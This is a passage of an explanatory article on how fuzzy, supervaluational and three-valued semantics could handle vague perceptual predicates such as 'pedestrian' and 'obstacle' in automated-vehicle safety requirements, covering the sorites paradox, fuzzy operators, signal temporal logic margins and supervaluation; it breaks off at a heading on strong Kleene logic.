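# Fuzzy, supervaluational and three-valued semantics for vague perceptual predicates in specifications

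## Why a requirement about pedestrians has borderline cases

A perceptual predicate is a condition on what a sensor detects, such as "is a pedestrian" or "is an obstacle", used as a basic statement in a requirement. Safety requirements for automated vehicles depend on such predicates, and many of them are vague, meaning that some objects neither clearly belong to the category nor clearly fall outside it. Verification tools, which check a system or a recording of its behaviour against a requirement, require every basic statement to be true or false.

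Fuzzy, supervaluational and three-valued semantics do not require every statement to be simply true or false. Fuzzy semantics gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Supervaluational semantics evaluates the statement under many sharp boundaries, and three-valued semantics adds a third value for unsettled cases. Philosophers have mostly discussed these semantics in connection with ordinary words such as "tall" and "heap". For a specification, the main question is whether anyone can check a requirement that uses them, or whether they only move the sharp boundary somewhere else.

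### How a verification tool reads the requirement

Take the requirement "when a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path, braking begins within two frames". A frame is one image, or one set of sensor readings, in a recording. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, present a logic for requirements on what a vehicle perceives, together with a program that checks recordings against them. The program takes a list of objects for each frame. Each object has an identity number, a class such as "car" or "cyclist", a class probability and a position. In a notation close to theirs, with an extra signal for the brakes, the requirement becomes:

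□ ∀x ( (pedestrian(x) ∧ in-path(x)) → ◇[0,2] braking )

The formula means that in every frame (□), for every object x in that frame (∀x), if x is a pedestrian and (∧) x is in the path, then (→) the vehicle is braking in that frame or one of the next two (◇[0,2]).

The tool evaluates the requirement from the inside out. It looks up the class of each object to get true or false for "pedestrian", then does the same for "in the path". "And" is true when both parts are true. The conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. "Always" is true when the conditional holds in every frame, so the whole recording fails if the conditional is false in even one frame. This procedure relies on the classical account of meaning, which *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (Bennett and Gomez Alvarez, 2023) sets out and then departs from. In the classical account, a predicate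 stands for a set of objects with no partial members, and "c is P" is true exactly when the object c belongs to the set.

Whether a recording meets the requirement can depend on how one road user is classified. Hekmatnejad and colleagues show six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, with classes from an object detector. One road user has the class "cyclist" in frames 0 and 1 and "pedestrian" in frame 2. Suppose this person is in the vehicle's path throughout and keeps the class "pedestrian" from frame 2 on, and the vehicle brakes from frame 4 on. The recording passes because the first frame with a pedestrian is frame 2 and braking begins two frames later. If the class had been "pedestrian" from the start, the deadline would have been frame 2 and the recording would have failed, even though the events on the street were the same.

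Hekmatnejad and colleagues treat the change of class as a fault, and one of their requirements forbids it. This is right when the detector has misclassified an ordinary cyclist, but less obviously right when a person is halfway onto the saddle, because there may be no correct class for the detector to keep.

Requirements from actual projects have the same gap. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, contains the requirement that the recognition component identify pedestrians whenever the radar returns a time to collision below 4 seconds for the object. The SMIRK team checked the 4-second threshold against braking distances at different speeds, but the requirement doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian.

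### Two running examples

The first example is "obstacle", for debris on the road. Fix the vehicle, its speed and the material of the debris, so that only height matters. A concrete block 20 cm high is an obstacle and a chip 2 cm high is not. In between, any cut-off from 5 to 15 cm would be reasonable. (The figures are for illustration, and the two ends of that range are hardly sharp themselves.)

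The second distinction is between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for a person with a bicycle, and it has no single scale like height. The person may push the bicycle, scoot along with one foot on a pedal, swing a leg over the frame, or sit and coast. Image labellers need a rule for these cases. The supplement to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) defines the class "person" as humans who would primarily rely on their legs to move, explicitly including those who push a bicycle or stand beside it with both legs on the same side. It puts humans who rely on a device for movement in a separate class, "rider".

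Courts have also needed a rule for borderline cases. In the English case Crank v Brooks (1980), which London Cyclist quotes, the judge held that a woman pushing her bicycle over a crossing was clearly a "foot passenger", but would not have been if she had used it as a scooter, with one foot on the pedal. In *Selby (Justin) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a 1994 motorcycle case, the test for riding was whether the machine carries the person as it moves on its wheels, even if the person's feet propel it. The opening article of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) defines "cycle", "moped" and "driver", but not "pedestrian".

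These rules classify pushing a bicycle the same way. Scooting is harder to classify. The judge in Crank v Brooks put it outside "foot passenger", but under the Cityscapes wording an annotator could defend either label, because a scooting person relies on a leg and a device at once. Neither rule specifies when a pedestrian mounting a bicycle becomes a cyclist.

### What makes a case borderline

A borderline case is an object to which a predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when everything relevant about the object is known. For example, measuring a 10 cm block, weighing it and photographing it from all sides does not settle whether it is an obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1902 that the uncertainty comes from indeterminate habits of language, not from the interpreter's ignorance.

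A borderline case is different from a case where the observer lacks evidence. A 20 cm block in fog is an obstacle even if a camera cannot make it out. The predicate is then unknown, meaning that it has a definite answer the observer cannot give. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, illustrates the difference with a basketball team whose minimum height is either exactly 183 cm or exactly 184 cm, but nobody has told us which. We cannot sort the students into eligible and ineligible, but a sharp line exists and someone could tell us where it is. "Tall" seems to have no such line. On the road, using a better sensor or driving a few metres closer removes the unknown cases but leaves the borderline ones.

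A term is ambiguous when it has several meanings, and whoever writes a requirement can resolve the ambiguity by stating which one is meant. Much of the trouble with "pedestrian" is ambiguity. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) begins with a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests writing "person" instead, because that reflects the actual intent. Similarly, Cityscapes labels wheelchair users as "rider", but a specification writer who wants "pedestrian" to include them can state that. Fixing the meaning doesn't, however, make it any easier to classify the person halfway onto the bicycle.

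A term is general when it covers many different things. "Obstacle" covers bricks, tyres and planks, and this does no harm to a verification tool. Generality does not by itself create borderline cases, since "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers and has none.

A detector that switches between classes doesn't prove that a case is borderline either. In March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, the software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Using data from the lidar, a laser sensor, it classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds and "vehicle" at 4.2, then alternated between the two from 3.8 seconds. WNYC's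 *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the classification was "bicycle" by 1.2 seconds.

Herzberg was walking with a bicycle in hand, which both the Cityscapes rule and the English judge treat as a clear case of a pedestrian, so the software was wrong. Its labels still had consequences, because it predicted an object's path from its class and discarded the tracking history each time the class changed. A tool that checked the braking requirement using the software's own classes would have found no pedestrian in those early seconds, and so no breach.

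### The sorites paradox

One might hope that borderline cases are a nuisance at the edges which a tool can safely ignore. The sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap") shows that they reach further. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), which its editors last revised in 2025, gives three conditions for it: a finite series of values on the dimension that decides whether the predicate applies, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a predicate that is true of the first value and false of the last. Debris by height meets all three. Following the steps of Mahtani's version, which uses the heights of students:

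1. A block 200 mm high is an obstacle.
2. For any height, if a block of that height is an obstacle, so is a block 1 mm lower.
3. So a block 199 mm high is an obstacle (from 1 and 2).
4. So a block 198 mm high is an obstacle (from 3 and 2).
5. After 199 such steps, a block 1 mm high is an obstacle.

The vehicle now has to brake for a sheet of cardboard. The argument also works in the other direction. If a 1 mm sheet is not an obstacle, and adding a millimetre never turns a non-obstacle into an obstacle, then the 200 mm block is not an obstacle either, and the vehicle may drive into it.

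Each step uses only the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". The first premise is beyond dispute, so only the second is open to question. It is an instance of the tolerance principle, which says that a small enough change never affects whether a predicate applies. The principle sounds right, since nobody would defend braking for a 100 mm block but not for a 99 mm one. But rejecting it in classical logic means accepting a sharp boundary, a height at which a block is an obstacle while a block 1 mm lower is not. A verification tool has such a boundary built in, because its set of obstacles always has a lowest member.

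A recording of someone getting onto a bicycle provides a series of cases from pedestrian to cyclist without any measuring. The first frame shows a pedestrian and the last shows a cyclist, but at the 0.04-second spacing of the KITTI frames above, any two neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A tool that evaluates frame by frame has to place the change from pedestrian to cyclist somewhere in this series.

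Philosophers have answered the paradox in several ways, and most of the proposals for specifications descend from one of them:

- *Epistemicism* keeps classical logic and holds that "obstacle" has a sharp boundary whose location we cannot know. The tolerance principle is just false. An engineer may take comfort that the tool's logic was correct all along, but gets no number to put into it.
- *Degree theories* let truth fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the blocks get lower. Each step of the argument then loses a little truth, and the losses add up.
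- *Three-valued theories* put the blocks between the clear cases into a third category, neither true nor false.
- *Supervaluationism* considers every admissible way of drawing the line, here every cut-off from 5 to 15 cm, and counts a statement as true only if it is true on all of them. "A 10 cm block is an obstacle" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. The tolerance principle is false on every one.
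- *Contextualism* holds that the boundary shifts with the situation of the person who judges. In one version, any two neighbouring blocks get the same verdict while someone compares them, but no single context makes all those verdicts hold together.

### Checkable requirements and the plain cut-off

Comparing these answers as tools for specification requires a standard that does not already favour true-or-false logic. The standard used here is whether a requirement is checkable, meaning that it comes with a stated procedure that returns the same result (pass, fail or inconclusive) whoever carries it out. "Brake for obstacles" is not checkable as it stands, because two competent testers can watch a vehicle roll over a 10 cm block and give opposite verdicts. This standard only requires testers to agree, so a bad requirement can still meet it.

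The simplest way to make the requirement checkable is to stipulate that "obstacle" means "at least 10 cm high" and to specify how height is measured, including how it is rounded. Existing tools need no change, and classical logic still applies in full. The sorites argument also fails, since its second premise is false of the stipulated word. An object 100 mm high counts as an obstacle and one 99 mm high does not, which is unproblematic because the boundary was set by decision. Any more elaborate semantics has to offer something that this stipulation does not.

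The first problem with stipulating a cut-off is that the term loses its connection with the word's ordinary meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness observes that a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Listeners will take the cut-off as a special use for a special purpose, and a speaker who admits this no longer has to defend the line as the true one. In a specification, that admission tends to get lost. If "obstacle" is defined as anything at least 10 cm high, a vehicle that passes has braked for everything of that height or more, but a reader of the safety report will take this to mean that it brakes for obstacles in the ordinary sense.

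The verdict also depends on which reasonable cut-off is chosen. For example, a vehicle that brakes reliably for blocks at least 10 cm high and never for lower ones would pass with a cut-off of 10 cm and fail with one of 8 cm, both of which are reasonable. Near the cut-off, a measuring error of a millimetre can also reverse the verdict, although the danger on the road has hardly changed.

Some stipulations are still much better than others. The same encyclopedia entry suggests judging a sharpened meaning by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much of clear existing usage it preserves. A cut-off of 30 cm would be as easy to check as one of 10 cm, but a vehicle could then hit a 20 cm block without violating the requirement. SMIRK's stipulation of 4 seconds has a good reason behind it, and a team could similarly base a height for debris on the vehicle's ground clearance. The case for a plain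 cut-off seems to me strongest where a measurable quantity tracks the hazard, because an engineer can then justify a number on safety grounds and drop the ordinary word.

There is no such quantity for "pedestrian". According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), defining the word in a formal language brings in "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", which are no easier to specify in terms of pixels. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, ask for a "concept specification" that lists the poses and activities to cover, along with conditions such as lighting, clothing and how much of the person is hidden. Such a list settles many disputes in advance, as the Cityscapes rule does for people who push bicycles, but it is also written in ordinary words, and "primarily rely on their legs" has borderline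 cases of its own. In practice, training data is often used in place of the missing definition. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls such data an implicit specification and finds it no more mathematically precise than the sentence it replaces.

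## Degrees of membership and graded requirements

A 10 cm cut-off for "obstacle" puts a 99 mm block in the same class as a sheet of cardboard. Degree theories avoid this by letting "obstacle" apply to some blocks more than to others. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced the mathematics for this. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which assigns every object a membership degree from 0 to 1. An ordinary set is the special case in which the function takes only the values 0 and 1. One of Zadeh's examples is the set of numbers much greater than 1, in which 10 has degree 0.2, 100 has degree 0.95 and 500 has degree 1. Zadeh called this kind of description "precise, albeit subjective". The function gives 100 an exact degree, but another author might have chosen 0.9.

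Joseph Goguen applied the idea to vague language in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites paradox, he suggested replacing two-valued logic with a logic of infinitely many values. In such a logic, "This block is an obstacle" is true to the degree that the block belongs to the fuzzy set of obstacles. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez describe fuzzy logic as the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists, whereas many philosophers favour supervaluationism.

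### A membership function for "obstacle"

For road debris, the simplest curve is a straight line across the disputed range. With h as the height in centimetres, the degree μ(h) is:

- 0 if h is at most 5
- (h − 5)/10 if h is between 5 and 15
- 1 if h is at least 15

A 6 cm block is then an obstacle to degree 0.1, an 8 cm block to degree 0.3 and a 10 cm block to degree 0.5. A one-millimetre difference changes the degree by at most 0.01.

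The degree 0.5 means that the 10 cm block is a borderline obstacle, not that its status is unknown. It therefore doesn't mean that half of all 10 cm blocks are obstacles, or that this one has an even chance of being one. Zadeh insisted that fuzzy sets have nothing to do with statistics, although a membership function can look much like a probability function.

### Rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if"

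A requirement combines several predicates, so a degree theory needs a rule for computing the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B. Such a function is a t-norm if it meets four conditions: the order of the two parts doesn't matter, the grouping of three or more parts doesn't matter, raising the degree of a part never lowers the result, and combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. When the degrees are all 0 or 1, every t-norm gives the same result as the classical "and".

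Three t-norms matter most, because every other continuous t-norm is a patchwork of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains. Each has a matching "or", "if" and "not":

| | Gödel (minimum) | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | min(a, b) | a × b | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| a or b | max(a, b) | a + b − a × b | min(a + b, 1) |
| if a then b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | min(1 − a + b, 1) |
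| not a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 − a |

A 10 cm block near the edge of the lane might be an obstacle to degree 0.5 and in the vehicle's path to degree 0.8. "It is an obstacle and in the path" then has degree 0.5 by the minimum, 0.4 by the product and 0.3 by Łukasiewicz's rule. The minimum is the most lenient choice because no t-norm can exceed it. These rules use only the degrees of the parts, which is a problem when two predicates are linked in meaning, as "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are.

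In each column, the degree of "a or b" is 1 minus the degree of "1 − a and 1 − b". The degree of "if a, then b" is the highest c for which "a and c" is no truer than b. This makes the conditional as true as possible without letting anyone use it to infer b to a higher degree than b has. "Not a" is then defined as "if a, then b" where b has degree 0.

Many authors combine operators from different columns. Zadeh used minimum and maximum with 1 − a for "not". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares such operators for use in training neural networks. It also uses 1 − a for "not" throughout, and it lists a second family of conditionals, in which "if a then b" means "not a, or b". With the maximum for "or", this gives max(1 − a, b).

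The choice of conditional strongly affects the braking requirement. If a vehicle drives over a 6 cm block without braking, "the block is an obstacle" has degree 0.1 and "the vehicle brakes" has degree 0. The conditional "if it is an obstacle, the vehicle brakes" then has degree 0.9 under both Łukasiewicz and "not a, or b". Under the Gödel and product conditionals in the table it has degree 0, the same as for a vehicle that drives into a concrete wall. These two make ignoring a block completely acceptable up to 5 cm and completely unacceptable immediately above, so the requirement has a sharp boundary at the lower end of the gradual curve.

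### The sorites argument with degrees

*Fuzzy Logic* answers the sorites paradox by treating each step as almost true, and a conclusion need only be as true as its premises combined. In the debris series, membership falls by 0.01 with each millimetre from 150 mm down to 50 mm, so Łukasiewicz's "if" gives degree 0.99 to each statement of the form "if a block of this height is an obstacle, so is one 1 mm lower".

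"A 150 mm block is an obstacle" has degree 1. Combining it with the first conditional by Łukasiewicz's "and" gives 1 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.99 for the 149 mm block. The next step gives 0.98, and after a hundred steps the guaranteed degree for the 50 mm block is 0. At every height, the guaranteed degree equals the degree on the curve. Each step seems harmless because it lowers the degree by only 0.01, but the reductions add up, so the vehicle needn't brake for cardboard.

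The explanation depends on Łukasiewicz's operators, however. The Gödel conditional gives the step from 100 mm to 99 mm a degree of 0.49, which is too low to count as "almost true". The Gödel and product conditionals both give the step from 51 mm to 50 mm a degree of 0, because its first part is slightly true and its second part is not true at all. A statement about all heights standardly takes the degree of its least true instance, so the tolerance principle has degree 0.99 with Łukasiewicz's operators and 0 with the other two sets.

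### "Always" over a hundred frames

A requirement on a recording also needs degrees for "always" and "eventually". *Formally Reasoning About Quality* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) gives "always A" the lowest degree that A has at any moment and "eventually A" the highest, as is usual. But "always" works like a long "and", so a specifier could build it from another t-norm. For n frames, as van Krieken and colleagues set out, the product version multiplies the degrees. The Łukasiewicz version adds them, subtracts n − 1 and replaces any negative result with 0.

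If "detected" has a degree of 0.99 in each frame, the degree of the requirement "the pedestrian is detected in all 100 frames" depends on the rule for conjunction. The minimum is 0.99, the product is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, and Łukasiewicz's rule gives 99 − 99 = 0. The hundred steps of 0.99 in the sorites argument came to 0 by the same calculation.

| Recording | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
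|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frames at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 frames at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 99 frames at 1 and one at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The operators also rank recordings differently. The minimum gives a recording with a hundred slightly imperfect frames a much higher value than one with a single bad frame, while the product and Łukasiewicz operators give it a lower one. The values of these two operators also fall as a recording gets longer, so a vehicle could improve its result by being tested for half as long.

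The right operator depends on what the 0.99 means. A membership degree isn't a chance, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the product can't be read as the chance of a hundred detections in a row. That reading would require independent frames with a 0.99 chance of a detection in each. If the number describes how well the word fits one unchanging object, the minimum seems better, because looking at the same object a hundred times doesn't make it less of a pedestrian. Łukasiewicz's rule suits a case where the harm from small shortfalls accumulates. *Fuzzy Logic* describes a betting game by Robin Giles that supports such a reading. Players pay a dollar for each basic claim that fails a test, and a player's expected loss is 1 minus the degree of the statement they began with.

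The requirement "Always detected, to a degree of at least 0.9" cannot be checked until the specification states which operator to use, because two testers using different operators can compute 0.99 and 0 from the same recording.

### Signed margins in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as speed or distance. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, for example "the distance to the object is at least 2 m". Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, and Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, developed a quantitative semantics that assigns each requirement a signed margin instead of true or false.

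For the statement about distance, the margin at each moment is the distance minus 2 m. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower margin and "or" the higher. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the specified period and "eventually" the highest. If the vehicle's closest distance is 2.3 m, "the distance is always at least 2 m" has a margin of 0.3 m. If the closest distance is 1.9 m, the margin is −0.1 m. A positive margin means that the recording meets the requirement and a negative one that it violates it, so pass or fail still depends on the specifier's choice of 2 m.

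The size of the margin is still useful because, with a margin of 0.3 m, measurement errors below 0.3 m cannot change the verdict. This deals with one of the problems of a plain cut-off. Test engineers also search for driving situations that push the margin towards zero and below, because a low margin shows where a failure is close. For a realistic model of a moving vehicle, no general algorithm can prove that the margin stays positive in every situation, so margins are mainly used for testing and for monitoring single recordings.

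Although the rules resemble Zadeh's, a margin is not a membership degree. With a cut-off of 10 cm for "obstacle", blocks of 20 cm and 40 cm have margins of 10 cm and 30 cm, but both are obstacles to degree 1. A 10 cm block has a margin of 0 and a degree of 0.5. For the straight-line curve, one can compute the degree by dividing the margin by 10 cm, adding 0.5 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The divisor is the width of the range in which competent speakers may disagree. It comes from how people use the word "obstacle", and the recorded signal does not contain it.

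The lower of two margins also depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose a block is 5 cm above the height cut-off and 0.4 m inside the edge of the path. If the tool measures both in metres, the height margin is lower, at 0.05. If it measures height in centimetres and position in metres, the position margin is lower, at 0.4. The sign is the same either way, but the size means little until somebody decides how many centimetres of height are worth a metre of distance.

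### Languages for graded requirements

Some requirement languages have graded satisfaction built in. RELAX, which Jon Whittle and colleagues presented in 2009, is for systems that adapt to their surroundings while running. It defines phrases such as "as early as possible" and "as close as possible to" in a fuzzy temporal logic. "As close as possible to 20 m" corresponds to a fuzzy set with degree 1 at 20 m and lower degrees on either side. RELAX doesn't fix how quickly the degrees fall, so an engineer has to specify the curve before computing a result.

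Almagor and colleagues describe fuzzy temporal logics as those in which an event or state has a degree at each moment, and the formula takes its degree from these. The curve for "obstacle" would naturally supply such degrees. In their own language, degrees come instead from functions on the numbers from 0 to 1. The specifier can add any such functions to linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of "always", "next" and "eventually" for sequences of states.

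One such function is a weighted average. In one of their examples, a system should grant each request immediately and keep the grant for two steps, with a weight of 3/4 on the first step and 1/4 on the second. The formula has the value 1 if the system always does both, 3/4 if grants come immediately but last only one step, and 1/4 if they come one step late. "Grant" is either true or false at each step. The weight of 3/4 reflects how much the designer values promptness and doesn't depend on whether any word in the specification is vague.

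Almagor and colleagues also showed that evaluating such a formula on a single recording takes polynomial time. Model checking finds the lowest value over all runs that a model of the system allows. It needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the formula (PSPACE), as it does for ordinary LTL. Synthesis, the automatic construction of a system with the best achievable value, can take doubly exponential time, again as for ordinary LTL. These results hold if the added functions are not themselves harder to compute.

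Grading takes this little computation because a formula of length n has at most 2ⁿ possible values, so an algorithm can check each possible threshold in turn. The method also works when basic statements have degrees of their own, provided those degrees come from a finite set. "Obstacle" would qualify if testers rounded heights to the millimetre, because the straight-line curve would then have only 101 values.

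Model checking gets harder if delay lowers a formula's value. In a second language from the same paper, "eventually" loses value with every step of waiting, and a formula can have infinitely many values. A tool can still decide whether a system reaches a given threshold, and for the common case of exponential decay this again takes polynomial memory. But if the language also allows averages, model checking becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A team that penalised late braking and averaged the result with a score for passenger comfort would be combining these two features.

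### Who fixes the curve

In these languages the designer usually supplies the numbers. *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, by Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, uses an operator that multiplies the value of part of a formula by a constant expressing the designer's priorities. One can also compute such constants from sample runs, but somebody has to rate the samples first.

A designer is entitled to set priorities, but it is less clear that they are entitled to decide to what degree a 10 cm block is an obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites paradox lists the need to justify particular numbers among the standard objections to degree theories, and there is little reason to choose a straight line from 5 to 15 cm except simplicity. A curve based on annotators' votes would at least reflect more than one person's opinion.

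Philosophers have also complained that degrees add sharp lines instead of removing them, with one boundary between blocks above and below degree 0.32, another at 0.33 and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness quotes Mark Sainsbury's comment that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The entry offers the possible reply that a polygon with many sides is a good model of a circle, even though a single straight line is a poor one. An engineer can accept that reply more easily than a philosopher, because a specification only needs a model of the word that is good enough to use.

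"Pedestrian" is harder to grade because there is no single measurement, such as height, to plot the degrees against. One person scoots along on a bicycle with a foot on the pedal, and another has stopped and is swinging a leg over the frame. Neither may be more of a pedestrian than the other, and they may not be equal either. But if each is given a numerical degree, one degree must be higher or the two must be equal. The same problem arises with "red", because two patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation at once.

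### What degree is good enough

When a requirement can be satisfied to a degree, somebody has to decide which degrees pass. Almagor and colleagues prove that for every formula of their first language and every set of acceptable values, there is an ordinary two-valued LTL formula that is true of exactly the runs whose value is in the set. The LTL formula can be exponentially longer than the graded one, which is a practical reason to prefer the graded version.

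"Brake for obstacles" can be read as "the block is not an obstacle, or the vehicle brakes". Here the negation of a statement with degree a has degree 1 − a, an "or" statement has the higher of its two parts' degrees, and the pass mark is 0.7. A vehicle that brakes satisfies the requirement to degree 1. A vehicle that doesn't brake satisfies it to 1 minus the block's degree as an obstacle, which is at least 0.7 only for blocks up to 8 cm. The graded requirement is therefore equivalent to "brake for anything higher than 8 cm".

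Changing one choice at a time shows how much each affects that figure. An S-shaped curve with the same two ends (3x² − 2x³, where x is the fraction of the way from 5 to 15 cm) moves the line from 8 to about 8.6 cm. A pass mark of 0.5 moves it to 10 cm. Replacing the conditional with the Gödel or product version from the table moves it to 5 cm for any pass mark above 0. The shape of the curve matters least in this example, although it looks like the most arbitrary choice.

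If the team then justifies 8 cm by the vehicle's ground clearance, it has a good argument for a plain cut-off of 8 cm and could have written that from the start. Degrees are more useful when a requirement combines several vague conditions. Suppose the vehicle must brake when a block is an obstacle and in its path, again with a pass mark of 0.7. If "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees, a vehicle that doesn't brake fails exactly when both degrees exceed 0.3, so the requirement amounts to two separate cut-offs. If "and" takes the product instead, and the conditional uses the matching "or", a vehicle that doesn't brake fails when the product exceeds 0.3. It must then brake for a 15 cm block if the block is in the path to a degree above 0.3, but for a 10 cm block only if that degree is above 0.6. A specifier may well want this trade-off, and a separate cut-off for each word cannot express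 it.

Instead of a single pass mark, a team can use two levels, as Zadeh suggested, and treat everything between them as indeterminate. If a requirement passes at 0.8 or more and fails at 0.2 or less, a vehicle that ignores a block passes for blocks up to 7 cm, fails for blocks of 13 cm or more, and gets an inconclusive result in between. The team then has to justify two numbers instead of one. It can also set no pass mark and use the degrees only to compare software versions on the same recordings. This requires agreement on the curve and the operators but not on what is good enough, and it doesn't show whether the vehicle is fit for the road.

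## Many admissible boundaries: supervaluation and its use in model checking

A membership curve for "obstacle" needs an exact degree for every height. Supervaluational semantics starts instead from the sharp cut-offs that would be reasonable, which a team is more likely to agree on. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, worked out the standard version for vague language. Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, in which the rules for a word settle some cases and leave others open. Speakers could settle the open cases by a decision that extends the word's meaning without changing it. One of Fine's artificial examples is a predicate with only two rules, that it applies to every number above 15 and that it does not apply to any number below 13. Neither rule covers 13, 14 or 15.

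### Precisifications and supertruth

A precisification is an admissible way of drawing a sharp boundary for a vague predicate. For "obstacle", each cut-off height from 5 to 15 cm gives a precisification on which a block is an obstacle if it is at least that high. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every precisification, and superfalse if it is false on every one. Fine identifies truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity, so some statements are neither true nor false.

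| "This block is an obstacle" | Cut-off 5 cm | Cut-off 8 cm | Cut-off 12 cm | Cut-off 15 cm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm block | true | true | true | true | supertrue |
| 10 cm block | true | true | false | false | neither |
| 3 cm block | false | false | false | false | superfalse |

Supervaluation doesn't need a scale. A team might accept three sharp rules for when a person with a bicycle becomes a cyclist: when a foot is on a pedal, when a leg has crossed the frame, or when neither foot touches the ground. Someone who scoots with one foot on a pedal is a cyclist only by the pedal rule. Someone who stands astride the bicycle at a red light, with both feet on the ground, is a cyclist only by the frame rule. Both are borderline, and the team doesn't have to decide which is more of a pedestrian, as it would with a membership function.

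Fine argues for supertruth from three conditions that any account should meet. Once every boundary is sharp, truth should be classical. Sharpening a boundary should never change a definite verdict. If a statement has no verdict, one way of sharpening should make it true and another false. If sharpening can always be completed, supertruth is the only account that meets these conditions.

The result depends on which precisifications are admissible, and Fine officially leaves "admissible" undefined. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, says that defining it is notoriously difficult. A checkable requirement needs a definition, so the specification has to contain the range of cut-offs or the list of rules.

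### Excluded middle without bivalence

"The 10 cm block is an obstacle or it is not" is supertrue, because every cut-off puts the block on one side or the other. The law of excluded middle therefore still holds. Bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, fails because "the 10 cm block is an obstacle" is neither true nor false.

Many people find it hard to accept that an "or" statement can be true when neither half is true. Fine replies that this objection confuses two notions of truth. If truth means truth on one particular cut-off, a true "or" statement does need a true half, but then every statement has a truth value. If truth means supertruth, some statements lack a truth value, and the half that makes the "or" statement true can change from one cut-off to the next. Fine calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale", and ambiguous sentences behave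 the same way. Suppose John has gone fishing. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place for money, but "John went to the bank" is true only if it means a riverside.

Supervaluation treats the sorites argument the same way. "Some block is an obstacle while a block 1 mm lower is not" is supertrue, because every cut-off produces such a pair. But each cut-off produces a different pair, so the change is not supertrue at any particular height. Fine admits that excluded middle is counter-intuitive for vague sentences, but accepts it because the rest of the theory requires it.

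### "Definitely" and valid arguments

Fine adds an operator, "definitely", to the language. "Definitely A" is true if A is true on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. A block is definitely an obstacle from 15 cm upwards, definitely not an obstacle below 5 cm, and borderline in between. The requirement "brake for everything that is definitely an obstacle" is therefore equivalent to a plain cut-off of 15 cm, and "brake for everything that is not definitely a non-obstacle" to one of 5 cm.

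If the range of cut-offs is exactly 5 to 15 cm, repeating "definitely" changes nothing, and the operator obeys S5, a standard logic of necessity. If the ends of the range are vague, Fine replaces the set of cut-offs with a set of such sets, then a set of those, and so on. The resulting logic, T, is weaker because something can be definitely so without being definitely definitely so.

The operator also makes it less clear which arguments are valid. Varzi distinguishes seven definitions of validity that a supervaluationist could adopt. All seven give the same logical truths as classical logic, but they differ on which arguments are valid. On the most popular definition, which Varzi calls global, an argument is valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. On the local definition, an argument is valid if, on each precisification, its conclusion is true whenever its premises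 are.

The argument "this block is an obstacle, so it is definitely an obstacle" is globally valid, since a supertrue premise makes the conclusion supertrue. It is not locally valid, because with a cut-off of 8 cm the premise is true of a 10 cm block and the conclusion is false. In classical logic, if B follows from A, then "not A" follows from "not B". Here that rule would give "this block is not definitely an obstacle, so it is not an obstacle", which would let a vehicle drive into every borderline block. Global validity does not allow this step, so anyone who accepts global validity has to give up the rule. Varzi prefers the local definition, which keeps all the classical rules.

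A safety argument that uses "definitely" should therefore state which definition it relies on. Without "definitely" and similar operators, both definitions give classical logic for arguments with a single conclusion, so a team can use a standard theorem prover.

### Strong Kleene logic

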